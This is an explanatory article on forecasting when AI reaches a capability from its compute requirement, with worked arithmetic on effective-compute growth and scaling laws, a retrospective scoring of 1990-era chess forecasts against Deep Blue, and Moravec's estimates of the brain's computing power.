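# Forecasting the compute needed for AI tasks, and how well such forecasts have predicted dates

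## What a compute requirement is and how it becomes a date

A compute-based forecast predicts when AI will be able to do a task by estimating how much computation the task needs, and then when somebody will have that much and be willing to pay for it. People have used the method since at least 1990, when the task was beating the world chess champion. They have since applied it to image recognition, to machines as powerful as the human brain, and to transformative AI, which means AI whose effect on the world would rival that of the Industrial Revolution. The method is attractive partly because computation has units and a price, which makes it much easier to count than ideas. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on what might follow human-level AI, says that the amount of computation a dollar buys has grown by about half every year for six decades.

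### Counting computation

Compute requirements are measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. FLOP are easily confused with FLOP per second, which measures a computer's speed. OpenAI's training run for the language model GPT-3 took two weeks in 2020. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI development, calculates that xAI's Colossus supercomputer could finish the same run in under two hours. Both runs would use the same number of FLOP.

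The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) defines training compute as all the arithmetic in a model's training run. Inference compute is the computation the finished model uses to answer a question or carry out a task.

One real model can illustrate both. Language models read and write text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and what they have learned sits in their parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. *ScAn-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for scaling research, gives the usual rule of thumb: running a model takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, and training takes about 6, because working out how to correct the parameters costs twice as much as running the model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion of them on any one token, and its developers trained it on 33 trillion tokens,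 as they report in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). So, roughly:

- training: 6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion ≈ 10^25 FLOP
- running: 2 × 49 billion ≈ 10^11 FLOP per token

An answer of a thousand tokens then takes about 10^14 FLOP. If the model writes a hundred thousand tokens of reasoning before answering, the total is nearer 10^16. DeepSeek would have to generate about 100 trillion tokens with the model to use as much computation as training it took. The estimates for running and training the model are both a little low, because they exclude the extra computation that long texts require and the further training DeepSeek did after the main run.

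### A requirement needs a task, a standard and a year

A compute requirement is the computation needed to reach a stated result with the methods of a stated year. Translating well enough for a tourist and translating well enough for a court are different problems, so the requirement has to specify the result. It also has to specify the year, because the compute needed for either problem depends on what programmers know how to do at the time.

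A single design choice can change the compute requirement, even within one company and one year. For *Kimi K2* (2025), the Chinese lab Moonshot compared versions of a design that sends each token through a few "experts", or sub-networks, out of a larger pool. To reach the same score for predicting text, a version that used one expert in 8 needed 1.69 times as much computation as a version that used one in 48, and a version that used one in 32 needed 1.15 times as much.

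Over several years the differences add up. Anson Ho points out in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) that OpenAI's small model gpt-oss-20b does substantially better than GPT-3 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, although both took the same training compute. More training can also improve a model less than expected. xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals such as GPT-5, according to *Where have the really big AI models gone?* in the AI newsletter Transformer. Some observers suspect that xAI lacked its competitors' improvements in method.

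A forecaster who sets a requirement of 10^30 FLOP is also making a claim about methods, because better methods can reach the same result with less computation. Such improvement in methods is called algorithmic progress. Forecasters usually fix the requirement at a base year and count later improvements as if they were extra hardware. Effective compute is physical computation multiplied by the gain from better methods since the base year.

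### The date formula

If effective compute grows by the same factor every year, the wait follows from a line of algebra. After *t* years the compute on hand is today's amount times the growth factor to the power *t*. Set that equal to the requirement, take logarithms, and the result is:

years to wait = log(requirement / compute used today) / log(yearly growth in effective compute)

Suppose a task requires 10^35 FLOP and the largest training run so far used 10^23. The gap is 12 orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. If effective compute triples each year, it grows by 0.477 orders of magnitude annually, so closing the gap takes 12 / 0.477, or about 25 years. If it grows tenfold each year, closing the gap takes 12 years.

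A tenfold error in the compute requirement causes a much smaller error in the forecast date, because the date depends on the logarithm of the requirement.

| Growth in effective compute per year | Wait from 10^23 to 10^35 FLOP | Shift in the date from a tenfold error in the requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 25 years | 2.1 years |
| 5× | 17 years | 1.4 years |
| 10× | 12 years | 1.0 year |
| 50× | 7 years | 0.6 years |

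The date is more sensitive to the growth rate. Going from threefold to tenfold growth brings the date 13 years closer. At threefold growth, the requirement estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of nearly two million to shift the date that much. A tenfold error in the requirement shifts the date by the same number of years however far off the target is, whereas an error in the growth rate shifts it more for a remote target than for a near one. With only two orders of magnitude to go, the difference between threefold and tenfold growth is about two years, roughly the same as the effect of a tenfold error in the requirement at threefold growth.

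The compute requirement still matters, because errors in it can be larger than a factor of ten. If compute grows threefold a year, an estimate that is off by ten orders of magnitude moves the date by 21 years.

The compute requirement and the compute used today must also be measured against the same year's methods. An undated summary by Epoch AI lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. A requirement of 10^35 FLOP is 8.3 orders of magnitude above that, or a bit over eight years away at tenfold growth per year. But if the requirement assumes 2020 methods, the compute figure for a 2025 model should be adjusted upward for five years of algorithmic progress. At a threefold gain per year, the adjustment is a factor of 243, which shortens the wait to just under six years.

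### How fast effective compute grows

Growth in physical compute is fairly well measured. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), which the institute updated in November, the training compute of leading language models has grown about 5× a year since 2020. The cost of training has grown 3.5× a year, and the performance a dollar buys in AI chips has grown about 1.49× a year since 2023. Multiplying those two figures gives 5.2, which roughly matches the growth in compute.

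Training runs have also become longer, by about 1.4× a year since 2020 on Epoch AI's estimate. It would be a mistake to multiply this in on top, since a run that lasts longer occupies its chips for longer and the bill already reflects that. The length has to come out of the spending figure, and 3.5 divided by 1.4 leaves 2.5:

2.5 (spending per month of training) × 1.4 (length of the run) × 1.49 (computation per dollar) ≈ 5.2

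Estimates of algorithmic progress are uncertain. Ho's best guess is that the training compute needed for a given level of capability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×. Ho adds that this guess might change from day to day. Other estimates are lower. One in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) is that the requirement halves every 8.4 months, or falls about 2.7× a year.

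Together, Ho's central guess and the physical trend imply that effective compute grows about fiftyfold a year. Genewein and colleagues multiply annual growth factors of 1.5 for hardware, 2.5 for investment and 3 for algorithms, get 11.25, and round down to 10 to be conservative. In the example above, the wait is 7 years at the first rate and 12 at the second. Most of the difference between the rates comes from the algorithmic term. Across Ho's whole interval, with the physical trend held at 5.2×, the wait ranges from 5 to 12 years.

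These rates also come from the recent past, and at least two of them look hard to sustain. Better chips and methods keep arriving during a training run, so beyond a certain length, a developer does better to start later than to train for longer. Epoch AI puts that length at about nine months and expects leading developers to reach it around 2027, with a 90% interval from 2025 to 2029. If runs stopped getting longer, the physical growth rate would fall from 5.2× to about 3.7×, unless developers compensated with more chips.

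Chip production also limits spending, though that limit is distant. Anthropic's spending on compute is growing about 4× a year and OpenAI's about 3×, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, a page of research summaries from November 2026, while the computing power of all the AI chips sold each quarter grows only about 2.5× a year. The leading labs can grow faster than chip production for a while because they started with a modest share of the world's AI compute. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20 to 30% of it in 2025. As that share rises, Epoch AI expects their growth to depend increasingly on total chip production. Growth is also uneven even when the trend holds. According to a headline in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, because the company put its effort into further training of a smaller model.

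The formula also multiplies its factors as though they were independent, which they may not be. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that the measured gain from better methods depends heavily on the amount of training compute, and that progress at small scales has been far slower than people had assumed. If so, part of what looks like algorithmic progress comes from larger training runs, and a slowdown in spending would slow that progress too. Forecasts that assume independent factors would then give dates that are too early if spending stalls.

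### The simplest scaling law

All of this takes the requirement as given. One way of getting it is from a scaling law, a fitted formula that relates a model's error to its size, its data or its training compute. In its simplest form:

error = floor + a × C^(−b)

For a language model, the error, or loss, measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen before. *C* is the training compute. The floor is the error that would remain however much compute one added, since nobody could predict every next word of a text. The constant *a* sets the initial size of the removable part of the error, and the exponent *b* sets how quickly that part shrinks as compute grows. The same form is also used outside language modeling. *Scaling Laws, Tabular Data and Actuarial Ratemaking Models* (2026) calls it standard and fits it to models for pricing insurance.

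Take *b* = 0.1, purely for illustration. Ten times the compute then leaves 79% of the removable error, and halving the removable error takes 2^10, or about a thousand times the compute. To turn the law into a requirement, one solves it for *C*:

C = (a / (error − floor))^(1/b)

The requirement is very sensitive to *b* because of the exponent 1/*b*. Halving the removable error takes about a thousand times the compute if *b* is 0.1, but about a million times if *b* is 0.05. That difference in slope might be hard to see on a graph, yet it moves the forecast date by about six years if compute grows threefold a year, or three years if it grows tenfold. The requirement also goes to infinity as the target error approaches the floor.

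These laws can be very accurate when extended a short way beyond the data. *Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models* (2026) tests one on an unusual type of network, whose units communicate in pulses somewhat as neurons do. The researchers fitted a curve to runs at four small compute budgets, extended it to a run ten times larger than any of them, and predicted an error of 2.74. The actual error was 2.76.

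But that extrapolation covers only one order of magnitude, and the example above needed twelve. It also predicts a model's error at predicting text, which is not what most people want to know. Forecasting when a model will be able to do a task also requires an estimate of how low that error must be, which the scaling law doesn't provide. Genewein and colleagues make a similar distinction. They consider the growth of compute more tractable than the translation of compute into capabilities, and they note that simple scaling laws have sometimes broken down.

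### Would more specialist work help?

Specialists could divide the inputs to the date formula among themselves. Chip engineers could study the price of computation, economists how much companies and governments will spend, and machine-learning researchers algorithmic progress and the compute requirement. None of them would need a view on the final date. One could then argue that more specialist work would make predicted dates more accurate, and that work on the requirement would be especially valuable because so few people have studied it.

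Lennart Heim, who trained as an electrical engineer, made a version of this case in 2021 in *Transformative AI and Compute*, a series of posts that grew out of a research project at Stanford. Heim started from Bio Anchors, Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast of transformative AI, and split its central question in two: how much compute the final training run needs, and how much somebody can afford in a given year. Affordability then divides into price, spending and algorithmic progress. (Cotra lets each of these level off eventually, which is more realistic than the constant growth in the simple formula.)

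Heim proposes that AI researchers publish the compute used for each model, along with the number format, the type and quantity of chips, how fully the run used them, the software, and the rough cost. Since many researchers don't have these figures readily available, Heim suggests building a tool that displays compute during training, as existing tools display error. Conferences could also make disclosure a condition of publication. Heim recommends that hardware forecasters separately consider improvements to current chips, savings from keeping designs in production longer, and entirely new kinds of computer, while allowing for surprises. They should also watch whether engineers are adapting algorithms to chips or chips to algorithms. Finally, they should be wary of FLOP per dollar as a measure, because it covers only arithmetic and leaves out memory and the connections between chips, either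 of which can limit a system's performance.

Nearly all of these proposals concern supply and reporting. They would help a forecaster estimate how much compute will be available, but would do little to show how much is needed. It is not obvious that requirements were the neglected part in 2021. Heim quotes a passage in which Cotra considered the hardware estimates in Bio Anchors unusually unstable and thought that talking to a hardware expert "could easily change my mind". Requirements may be the more neglected part now. Epoch AI maintains a database of more than 3,700 models and tracks chip sales and data centres, and there seems to be no equally systematic effort on requirements.

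Disclosure might be the most useful item on the list because it could reduce the uncertainty about algorithmic progress, the term that moved the example date between 5 and 12 years. Ho blames this huge uncertainty mainly on missing data, since outsiders often do not know how much compute went into a model.

A more basic doubt is that better compute estimates may add little if nobody knows which methods will suffice. If today's methods are enough once developers scale them up to something like the size of a brain, the date is probably close, and it depends more on what a few companies decide to spend over the next several years than on a more precise hardware forecast. If today's methods are not enough, a compute requirement calculated for them doesn't apply, and even an excellent projection of chip prices to 2050 can't be converted into a date.

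One reply is that a forecaster does not have to pick a single requirement. The forecaster can express uncertainty about methods by assigning probabilities across a wide range of requirements, and good supply estimates then show how quickly available compute will move through that range. Knowing how long scaling can continue is also useful if scaling keeps producing new abilities. Still, even people sympathetic to the method had modest expectations. Holden Karnofsky, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, wanted better compute projections but said in 2021 that he expected them to lead to conclusions similar to the existing ones. Heim, who quotes this remark, conceded that existing estimates of training compute might be good enough for trends over several years, provided they were right to within a factor of ten. By the date formula, an error of a factor of ten shifts the date by a year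 or two.

Arguments of this kind are hard to settle without a track record. In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) conclude that trends in compute have predictive value, but find that the field lacks forecasts that have come due and could be used to check its methods. That is certainly true of transformative AI, but forecasts for narrower targets, such as beating the world chess champion, can be checked because their dates have passed.

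## Chess: the speed needed to beat the world champion

Chess was a good test for the method because programmers could count the positions a machine examined each second and rate its play on the same scale as a human player's. It also had a clear target, which was to beat the world champion in a match at normal playing speed. IBM's Deep Blue did so against Garry Kasparov on 11 May 1997, so forecasts from around 1990 can be checked against that date.

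### From speed to playing strength

A chess program looks ahead by generating every legal move from the current position, then every reply to each of those, and so on down to some depth. Programmers measure depth in plies, where one ply is a move by one side. The program scores the final positions with an evaluation function, a formula that adds up the pieces and features such as the safety of the king. Then it works backward, assuming that each side will choose its best move.

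A typical position offers about 38 moves, so searching one ply deeper would multiply the work by about 38 if the program examined every move. Alpha-beta pruning reduces this factor to about six, as Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues explained in *A Grandmaster Chess Machine* (1990). If the program has already found a move that keeps the game level, and then sees that another move loses the queen to one reply, it can reject that move without examining the other replies. In the best case, it examines only one move at every second ply. The work then grows by a factor of 38 every two plies, or about 6.2 (the square root of 38) per ply.

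Chess players measure strength in Elo points. The difference *d* between two players' ratings predicts the share of the points the stronger one will take, with a draw counting as half a point:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A lead of 200 rating points predicts a score of 76%, and a lead of 400 predicts 91%. *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* puts masters at 2200 and grandmasters at 2500. Only 11 players had ever passed 2800 when it was written, and Kasparov's peak was 2851.

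In the 1970s programmers noticed that ratings rose almost in a straight line with search depth, by about 200 points per ply. Since a ply costs six times the work, speed converts into strength like this:

rating gain = 200 × log(speed-up) / log(6)

Doubling the speed then adds 77 points, and a tenfold increase adds 257. A forecaster who knows how many points the best machine is below the champion can calculate the speed it needs.

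### Belle against itself

Faster chess programs may also be better written, so comparing different programs doesn't isolate the effect of speed. Ken Thompson of Bell Labs avoided this problem by having Belle, the special-purpose chess machine he had built, play copies of itself that differed only in how deep they searched. The copy that looked four plies ahead took 16 of 20 points from the copy that looked three ahead, a score of 80%, which corresponds to a lead of 241 rating points.

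*A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess* (Heinz, 2000) surveys self-play experiments and reports that Belle gained an average of 246 rating points per ply at depths of 3 to 8. Thompson and Joe Condon then ran 300 more games at depths of 4 to 9. The average gain fell to 217 points, and there was some sign that the deeper plies added less. Regan places this drop beyond depth 7.

In 2005, Thompson recalled a rough calculation from the early 1980s that a machine searching 12 or 13 plies deep would be world class. Deep Blue averaged 12.2 plies in 1997. The match is impressive, but the answer was well known by the time Thompson told the story.

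The data available at the time could not support much confidence. Each pairing of Belle's copies played only 20 games. If one side scores 75% over 20 games, the 95% interval for its true scoring rate runs from 56% to 94%, equivalent to a rating lead of about 40 to 480 points. Heinz argues that a pairing needs at least 1,000 games and that no earlier experiment had settled whether returns from deeper search diminish. Heinz's own experiment, three years after Deep Blue's victory, showed that they do, at least for the commercial program Fritz 6. Over 17,150 games at depths of 5 to 12 plies, the deeper searcher won less often and drew more often as both sides searched deeper. Forecasters in 1990 had to guess whether returns would diminish, and they were extrapolating from depths of 9 or less to depths of 12 or more.

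### Three forecasts from around 1990

Feng-hsiung Hsu and three fellow graduate students at Carnegie Mellon University had built Deep Thought, which in 1988 became the first machine to beat a grandmaster in tournament play. Kasparov had said in January of that year that no computer would do this before 2000. By 1990 Deep Thought was searching 750,000 positions a second and playing at a level of about 2600, and most of the team had moved to IBM to build its successor.

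Hsu and colleagues planned a chip that would search at least 3 million positions a second. They expected 1,000 such chips working together to be at least 300 times as fast as one, which gives 900 million positions a second, or roughly a billion. An increase from 750,000 to a billion is a 1,333-fold speed-up, worth four plies and therefore 800 rating points. They therefore projected a rating of 3400, which they put at 500 points above Kasparov's record. They expected the machine to play its first game in 1992. They thought its speed alone would make it a serious challenger, and that with other planned improvements it would prevail, "perhaps as soon as 1992". Kasparov replied that such a machine might beat ordinary grandmasters, "But not Karpov and me!", because the best players could prepare for a machine's particular weaknesses.

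A second forecast appears in the textbook *Parallel Computing Works*. Robinson (1995), in *Speculation*, a section of that book, takes the Deep Thought of 1990 as its starting point and asks how strong a machine could be within five years. It multiplies three numbers:

500,000 positions per second × 30 (faster chips) × 250 (about 1,000 processors in parallel) = 3.75 billion

The total speed-up is 7,500-fold, or 12.9 doublings. The text extrapolates the flattening in Thompson's results to ratings above 2500, which makes each doubling worth only 40 points. The gain is therefore 515 points, enough to take a machine from a little above 2500 to a little above 3000. At the 77 points per doubling that Hsu's team was using, the same machine would have reached about 3500. The text calls its own extrapolation naive and adds that nobody really knew how such a machine would do against the best grandmasters.

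Hans Berliner led the group behind Hitech, a rival machine at Carnegie Mellon. In 1990 he and his colleagues published self-play results from 1,056 games between versions of Hitech and Lotech, a copy with some of the chess knowledge removed. An extra ply was worth 195 points to Hitech and 232 to Lotech, much as Thompson had found. Yet in an abstract that Regan quotes, they warned that projections had repeatedly overestimated the gain from speed, and that small increases in depth could not close a real gap in knowledge. They concluded that deeper search without more knowledge would not produce championship chess "in any foreseeable time". Murray Campbell co-wrote both this paper and the optimistic one by Hsu's team.

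### What Deep Blue did

Deep Blue arrived later and ran slower than planned. *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001) reports that the version that played Kasparov in February 1996 had 216 chips and searched 50 to 100 million positions a second. It was level after four games and lost the match 4–2. The 1997 version had 480 chips, averaged 126 million positions a second in its longer searches, and won 3.5–2.5. Hsu (1999) gives a higher sustained speed of 200 million positions a second. The chips' combined peak was about a billion, but the system never kept them all busy.

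| | Positions per second | Rating | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hsu and colleagues | 1 billion | 3400 | perhaps 1992 |
| Robinson | 3.75 billion | near 3000 | about 1995 |
| Berliner and colleagues | speed alone not enough | below champion | not foreseeable |
| Deep Blue, first match (lost) | 50–100 million | 2915 ± 200 | February 1996 |
| Deep Blue, rematch (won) | 126 million | 2850 ± 190 | May 1997 |

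Regan estimated the ratings for Deep Blue from the quality of its moves, using a later program as the judge. Deep Blue played about as well in the match it lost as in the match it won, though the margins of error are wide enough to hide a real improvement. Kasparov played far below his usual 2800 in both, at 2610 and 2585. Other estimates of Deep Blue's rating are similar, and none is near 3400. Hsu calculates about 2875 from the 1997 result but warns that six games are a small sample. The roboticist Hans Moravec, who used Deep Blue as evidence about the computing power of brains, rates it at 2700 to 2750 in a 1998 chart.

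It would be unfair to hold that number against Hsu's team directly, since they never got their billion positions a second. A better test is to feed the actual speeds into each conversion rate. Take Deep Thought at 2600 with 750,000 positions a second, and Kasparov at 2900, the record implied by the 1990 article. The expected scores over six games are then:

| Match | Expected at 200 points per ply | Expected at 40 points per doubling | Deep Blue's score |
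|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 4.4 to 4.8 | 2.5 to 2.8 | 2 |
| 1997 | 5.0 | 3.0 | 3.5 |

The textbook's rate does much better. Some of this must be luck, since there were only twelve games. Deep Blue also had far more chess knowledge than Deep Thought, which should have made it stronger apart from its extra speed, so each doubling of speed may have added less than 40 points.

Berliner and colleagues' pessimistic forecast is harder to score because it assumed search without more knowledge, and Deep Blue's designers added a great deal of knowledge. Deep Thought's evaluation function had about 120 adjustable parameters. The 1996 Deep Blue chip recognised about 6,400 features of a position, and the 1997 chip recognised more than 8,000, many of which addressed particular problems from the match Deep Blue lost in 1996. Campbell and colleagues say they considered the search good enough after 1996 and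 spent most of their time between the matches on evaluation.

In his 1998 slides *Designing a Single Chip Chess Grandmaster While Knowing Nothing About Chess*, Hsu treats speed as necessary but perhaps not sufficient. Deep Thought had played like a grandmaster in tournaments but not in matches, where a human opponent has time to find a weakness and keep exploiting it. Kasparov had made the same point in 1990, and he exploited such weaknesses in the last two games in 1996. So Berliner and colleagues were right that knowledge mattered, and right to warn generally about overestimates. But their conclusion would have misled anyone who took it to mean that a champion machine was far away, since the missing knowledge took seven years to add.

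### The requirement and the date

Hsu's team made two errors about speed that partly cancelled. At their conversion rate of 200 rating points per ply, closing the 300-point gap between Deep Thought and Kasparov would take another ply and a half, or about 11 million positions a second. That was roughly a tenth of the 126 million searched by the machine that won. But the team had planned for a billion, which more than made up for the underestimate.

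Their date was wrong for a different reason. They expected speed to rise from 750,000 to a billion in about two years, or 36-fold a year. It actually rose 168-fold between October 1990 and May 1997, a little more than doubling each year. The two errors can be corrected one at a time:

- With the right speed (126 million) and the planned growth, the forecast date would have been early 1992.
- With the planned speed (a billion) and the actual growth, it would have been early 2000.

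Knowing the exact speed required would therefore have made the predicted date slightly less accurate. The prediction was five years off because of the engineering schedule. Designing the chip took three years. The first chips arrived in September 1995 with faults, and the revised ones arrived in January 1996, a month before the first match.

The textbook also forecast the speed needed more accurately than the speed available, and by a wider margin. At 40 points per doubling, a 300-point gain takes 7.5 doublings, which would raise Deep Thought's 750,000 positions a second to about 136 million. The textbook doesn't give this number, but it is within a tenth of Deep Blue's average speed. Two years after the forecast's five-year deadline, the fastest chess machine was still 30 times slower than the 3.75 billion positions a second the textbook had described as plausible.

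That shortfall was partly a choice. By 1999 IBM had a supercomputer with over 4,000 processors, compared with Deep Blue's 30, and Hsu wrote that a chess machine more than a hundred times faster was possible for anyone willing to pay. Deep Blue's designers could also have made it two to four times faster with more work on the software, but they worked on its chess knowledge instead. A projection of how much computation people could assemble will overestimate how much they use if they can reach the goal with less.

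The date also depends on what counts as success. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) points out that winning one match does not show that a machine is the stronger player. On the Swedish rating list it uses, the top program first passed the highest human rating in 2006, when Rybka 1.2 reached 2902. That is nine years later than the date for winning a match against the champion. In 1999, Hsu also forecast that a new chip could let a desktop machine beat the champion in a formal match as early as 2000. The software program Deep Fritz did so in 2006, beating Vladimir Kramnik 4–2.

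### The same strength from less computation

These figures are all for the chess programs of the 1990s, and later programs needed far less computing speed. In *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), Hippke pitted Stockfish 8, a strong conventional chess program, against slower versions of itself and against older programs in about 10,000 matches. Hippke limited the number of positions it could search and found that its rating fell to Kasparov's 2850 at 68 million instructions per second, about the speed of a 486 desktop processor that went on sale in 1994. A household computer could therefore have played at Kasparov's level three years before Deep Blue beat him, if anybody had known how to write the program.

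In a 2021 follow-up, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, Hippke measured the program's speed directly instead of estimating it from general processor benchmarks, and revised the date to 1997. The program would have played at Kasparov's level on a desktop computer from that year. Ordinary desktop programs reached that level only around 2006, so better methods were worth roughly ten years of hardware progress.

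The gap is even larger for Deep Blue itself, which examined 126 million positions a second for three minutes, or about 23 billion per move. Interpolation from the follow-up's results puts Stockfish 8 at a rating of 2850 with about 80,000 positions per move, so Deep Blue examined nearly 300,000 times as many. The engine ratings come from games between programs, so their link to human ratings is loose. But even if they overstate Stockfish's strength by 200 points, the ratio is still above 60,000.

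Much of the saving comes from looking at fewer moves. Alpha-beta pruning never changes the result of a search to a given depth, but newer programs also use shortcuts that can. They search unpromising moves less deeply. They also test whether the side to move could skip its turn and still be winning, in which case a shallow search is usually enough. According to Regan, such methods reduce the factor by which the work grows with each ply from about six to under two. Over twelve plies, a factor of six gives about 2 billion positions and a factor of two gives about 4,000, although a ply in the smaller search is worth less because the program has skipped some of the moves. Researchers had already published the turn-skipping idea when Hsu's team was designing Deep Blue, but the team did not think the evidence for it was strong enough to build it into hardware. Campbell and colleagues later acknowledged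 that this kind of pruning might have improved the search significantly.

Stockfish has kept improving since version 8. The current version, Stockfish 18, has a rating of 3692, compared with an estimated 2747 for the original, according to *PAWN* (2026), a paper on the value of chess pieces. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a survey of ways to measure research progress, converts Stockfish's rating gains into equivalent gains in speed with the formula exp(gain/143), so that 99 points count as a doubling. By this formula, the 945-point gain from the original to Stockfish 18 is equivalent to a speedup of about 740 times. This is a rough guide, because the value of a doubling varies widely with speed. In Hippke's follow-up, halving the number of positions lowered Stockfish 8's rating by 14 points at the fast end and 335 at the slow end.

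### Computing power's share of the progress

Although better programs could save that much computation, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) found in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* that computing power explains most of the history of computer chess. (Neil Thompson is not the Thompson who built Belle.) They collected ratings and speeds for chess programs from 1957 to 2019 and fitted a straight line between rating and the logarithm of computing power. Across 31 observations, a tenfold increase in computing power went with 242 more rating points, and computing power accounted for 88% of the variation in ratings. In Go, with 104 observations since 1990, the gain was almost the same, at 246 points, but computing power accounted for only 49% of the variation.

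Chess programs and computers improved over the same decades, so a line fitted to computing power alone also captures any algorithmic progress made alongside it. The remaining 12% therefore doesn't measure how much algorithms contributed. Thompson and colleagues partly accept this when they describe their result as including the changes in algorithms needed to use more computing power. They defend the causal claim by arguing that engineers in these fields run experiments in which more computation improves results, and that organisations would hardly have paid for ever larger machines otherwise. These arguments support the view that computing power helps, but they don't show how much of the 88% is due to it.

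The scatter around the line may be more useful to a forecaster than the percentage. Chess programs typically fell about 180 points from the line. At 242 points per tenfold increase in computing power, that is equivalent to a factor of five or six, so a compute requirement taken from the chess trend would typically have been wrong by about that much. In Go, the typical distance was nearly 400 points, equivalent to a factor of about 40.

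Go programs also changed method more sharply than chess programs did. In 2006 programmers introduced Monte Carlo tree search, which in its original form judges a position by playing out many random games from it, and programs improved markedly. A forecaster in the 1990s could not have estimated the speed needed by a program that nobody had thought of. The astrophysicist Piet Hut told the New York Times in 1997 that it might be a hundred years before a computer beat humans at Go. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 19 years later. By Thompson and colleagues' count, it used roughly 7,500 times the computing power of Deep Blue.

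## Computing power equal to the brain: Moravec, Kurzweil and Legg

Chess forecasters could measure how much better a faster machine played. No machine with general intelligence existed to measure, so Hans Moravec of Carnegie Mellon University took the human brain as the target. He estimated how many instructions per second a computer would need to match the brain, then asked when a computer that fast would be cheap. The inventor Ray Kurzweil did much the same with a higher estimate. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, also tracked the growth of computing power, though by 2009 he no longer thought it was the main obstacle.

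### Scaling up from the retina

Moravec had spent years programming robots to see, so he began with the retina, a piece of nervous tissue whose job he knew how to program. Its output cable, the optic nerve, has about a million fibres, and each reports on edges or motion in one patch of the image about ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for one such report. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, goes from there to the whole brain, counting in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second:

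- 1 million reports × 100 instructions = 100 million instructions per image
- 100 million instructions × 10 images a second = 1,000 MIPS for the retina
- 1,000 MIPS × 100,000 (the brain's volume relative to the retina's) = 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions a second

The last step is much less certain than the others. Moravec's *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* calls it "a risky extrapolation". It assumes that a cubic centimetre of brain does about as much computing as a cubic centimetre of retina. Scaling by the number of neurons instead would give a much lower estimate of 1 million MIPS, because by Moravec's figures the retina has 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion, a ratio of only 1,000.

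The estimate also leaves about 1,000 instructions a second for each neuron, which Moravec thought was probably too few to simulate one. He had in mind instead efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together.

Moravec thought Deep Blue supported his estimate of the brain's computing power. Chess programs on ordinary computers used about 16,000 instructions per position, so Deep Blue, at 200 million positions a second, was equivalent to about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain. He found it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth. That would make the two about equal at chess, as they were.

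This is a weak check, because nobody could measure Kasparov's efficiency. If the brain estimate had been ten times lower, the implied efficiency would have been a third, which might have seemed plausible too. Better chess software also changes the result. On Hippke's first estimate, Stockfish 8 needs only 68 MIPS to play at Kasparov's level, which would make Kasparov's efficiency about one part in 1.5 million. Keeping the efficiency at a thirtieth would instead put the whole brain at about 2,000 MIPS, only twice what Moravec allowed for the retina.

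### From the brain's speed to a date

Moravec recounts in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004) how his estimate rose over the years. In 1974 he compared switching in the brain with switching in circuits and got 10^12 operations a second. For his 1988 book *Mind Children* he scaled up from the retina by number of neurons and got 10^13. Ten years later he scaled by volume, because brain neurons tend to be much larger than retinal ones, and got 10^14.

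Over the same period the date slipped by about 40 years. In 1974 Moravec thought that an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could connect a million of Intel's new one-chip computers within about ten years, for a few billion dollars. By the end of the 1970s he was hoping for the sort of effort that went into weapons laboratories, and a supercomputer in about 20 years. *Mind Children* expected a supercomputer costing $10 million to reach 10^13 operations a second before 2010, and a personal computer costing $1,000 to do so by 2030. (Moravec's 2004 account remembers this as a $10,000 computer by about 2020 or 2030.)

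The forecast date moved later mostly because the assumed budget shrank. Moravec's 1974 chart showed the price of transistors falling a hundredfold per decade. At that rate, raising the requirement from 10^12 to 10^14 delays the date by ten years, while cutting the budget from $3 billion to $1,000 delays it by 32.

In 1998 the largest supercomputers were within a factor of 100 of Moravec's estimate for the brain, 100 million MIPS, and he expected their successors to pass it in about a decade. But he saw no reason to use a $20 million machine to produce one artificial person when millions of real people were available. He thought humanlike machines would make economic sense once their "brains" cost about $1,000, and he expected home computers to reach 100 million MIPS before 2030.

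The date when AI programs would match the brain's computing power depends heavily on the growth rate. Moravec put the power available to individual AI programs in 1998 at 500 MIPS, which is 17.6 doublings short of his estimate for the brain. Computers doubled in capacity every two years after World War II, and at that rate programs would close the gap in 2033. The 1980s rate of a doubling every 18 months gives 2024, and the late-1990s rate of a doubling about every 12 months gives 2016.

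Hardware as powerful as the brain would not by itself give a machine human abilities. Moravec pictured those abilities as a landscape that computers were slowly flooding, with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and movement, hand-eye coordination and dealing with other people at the peaks. He expected the water to cover the peaks within another half century, by about 2048. *Superhumanism* (Platt 1995), a magazine profile, gives 2040 for robots with human-level intelligence.

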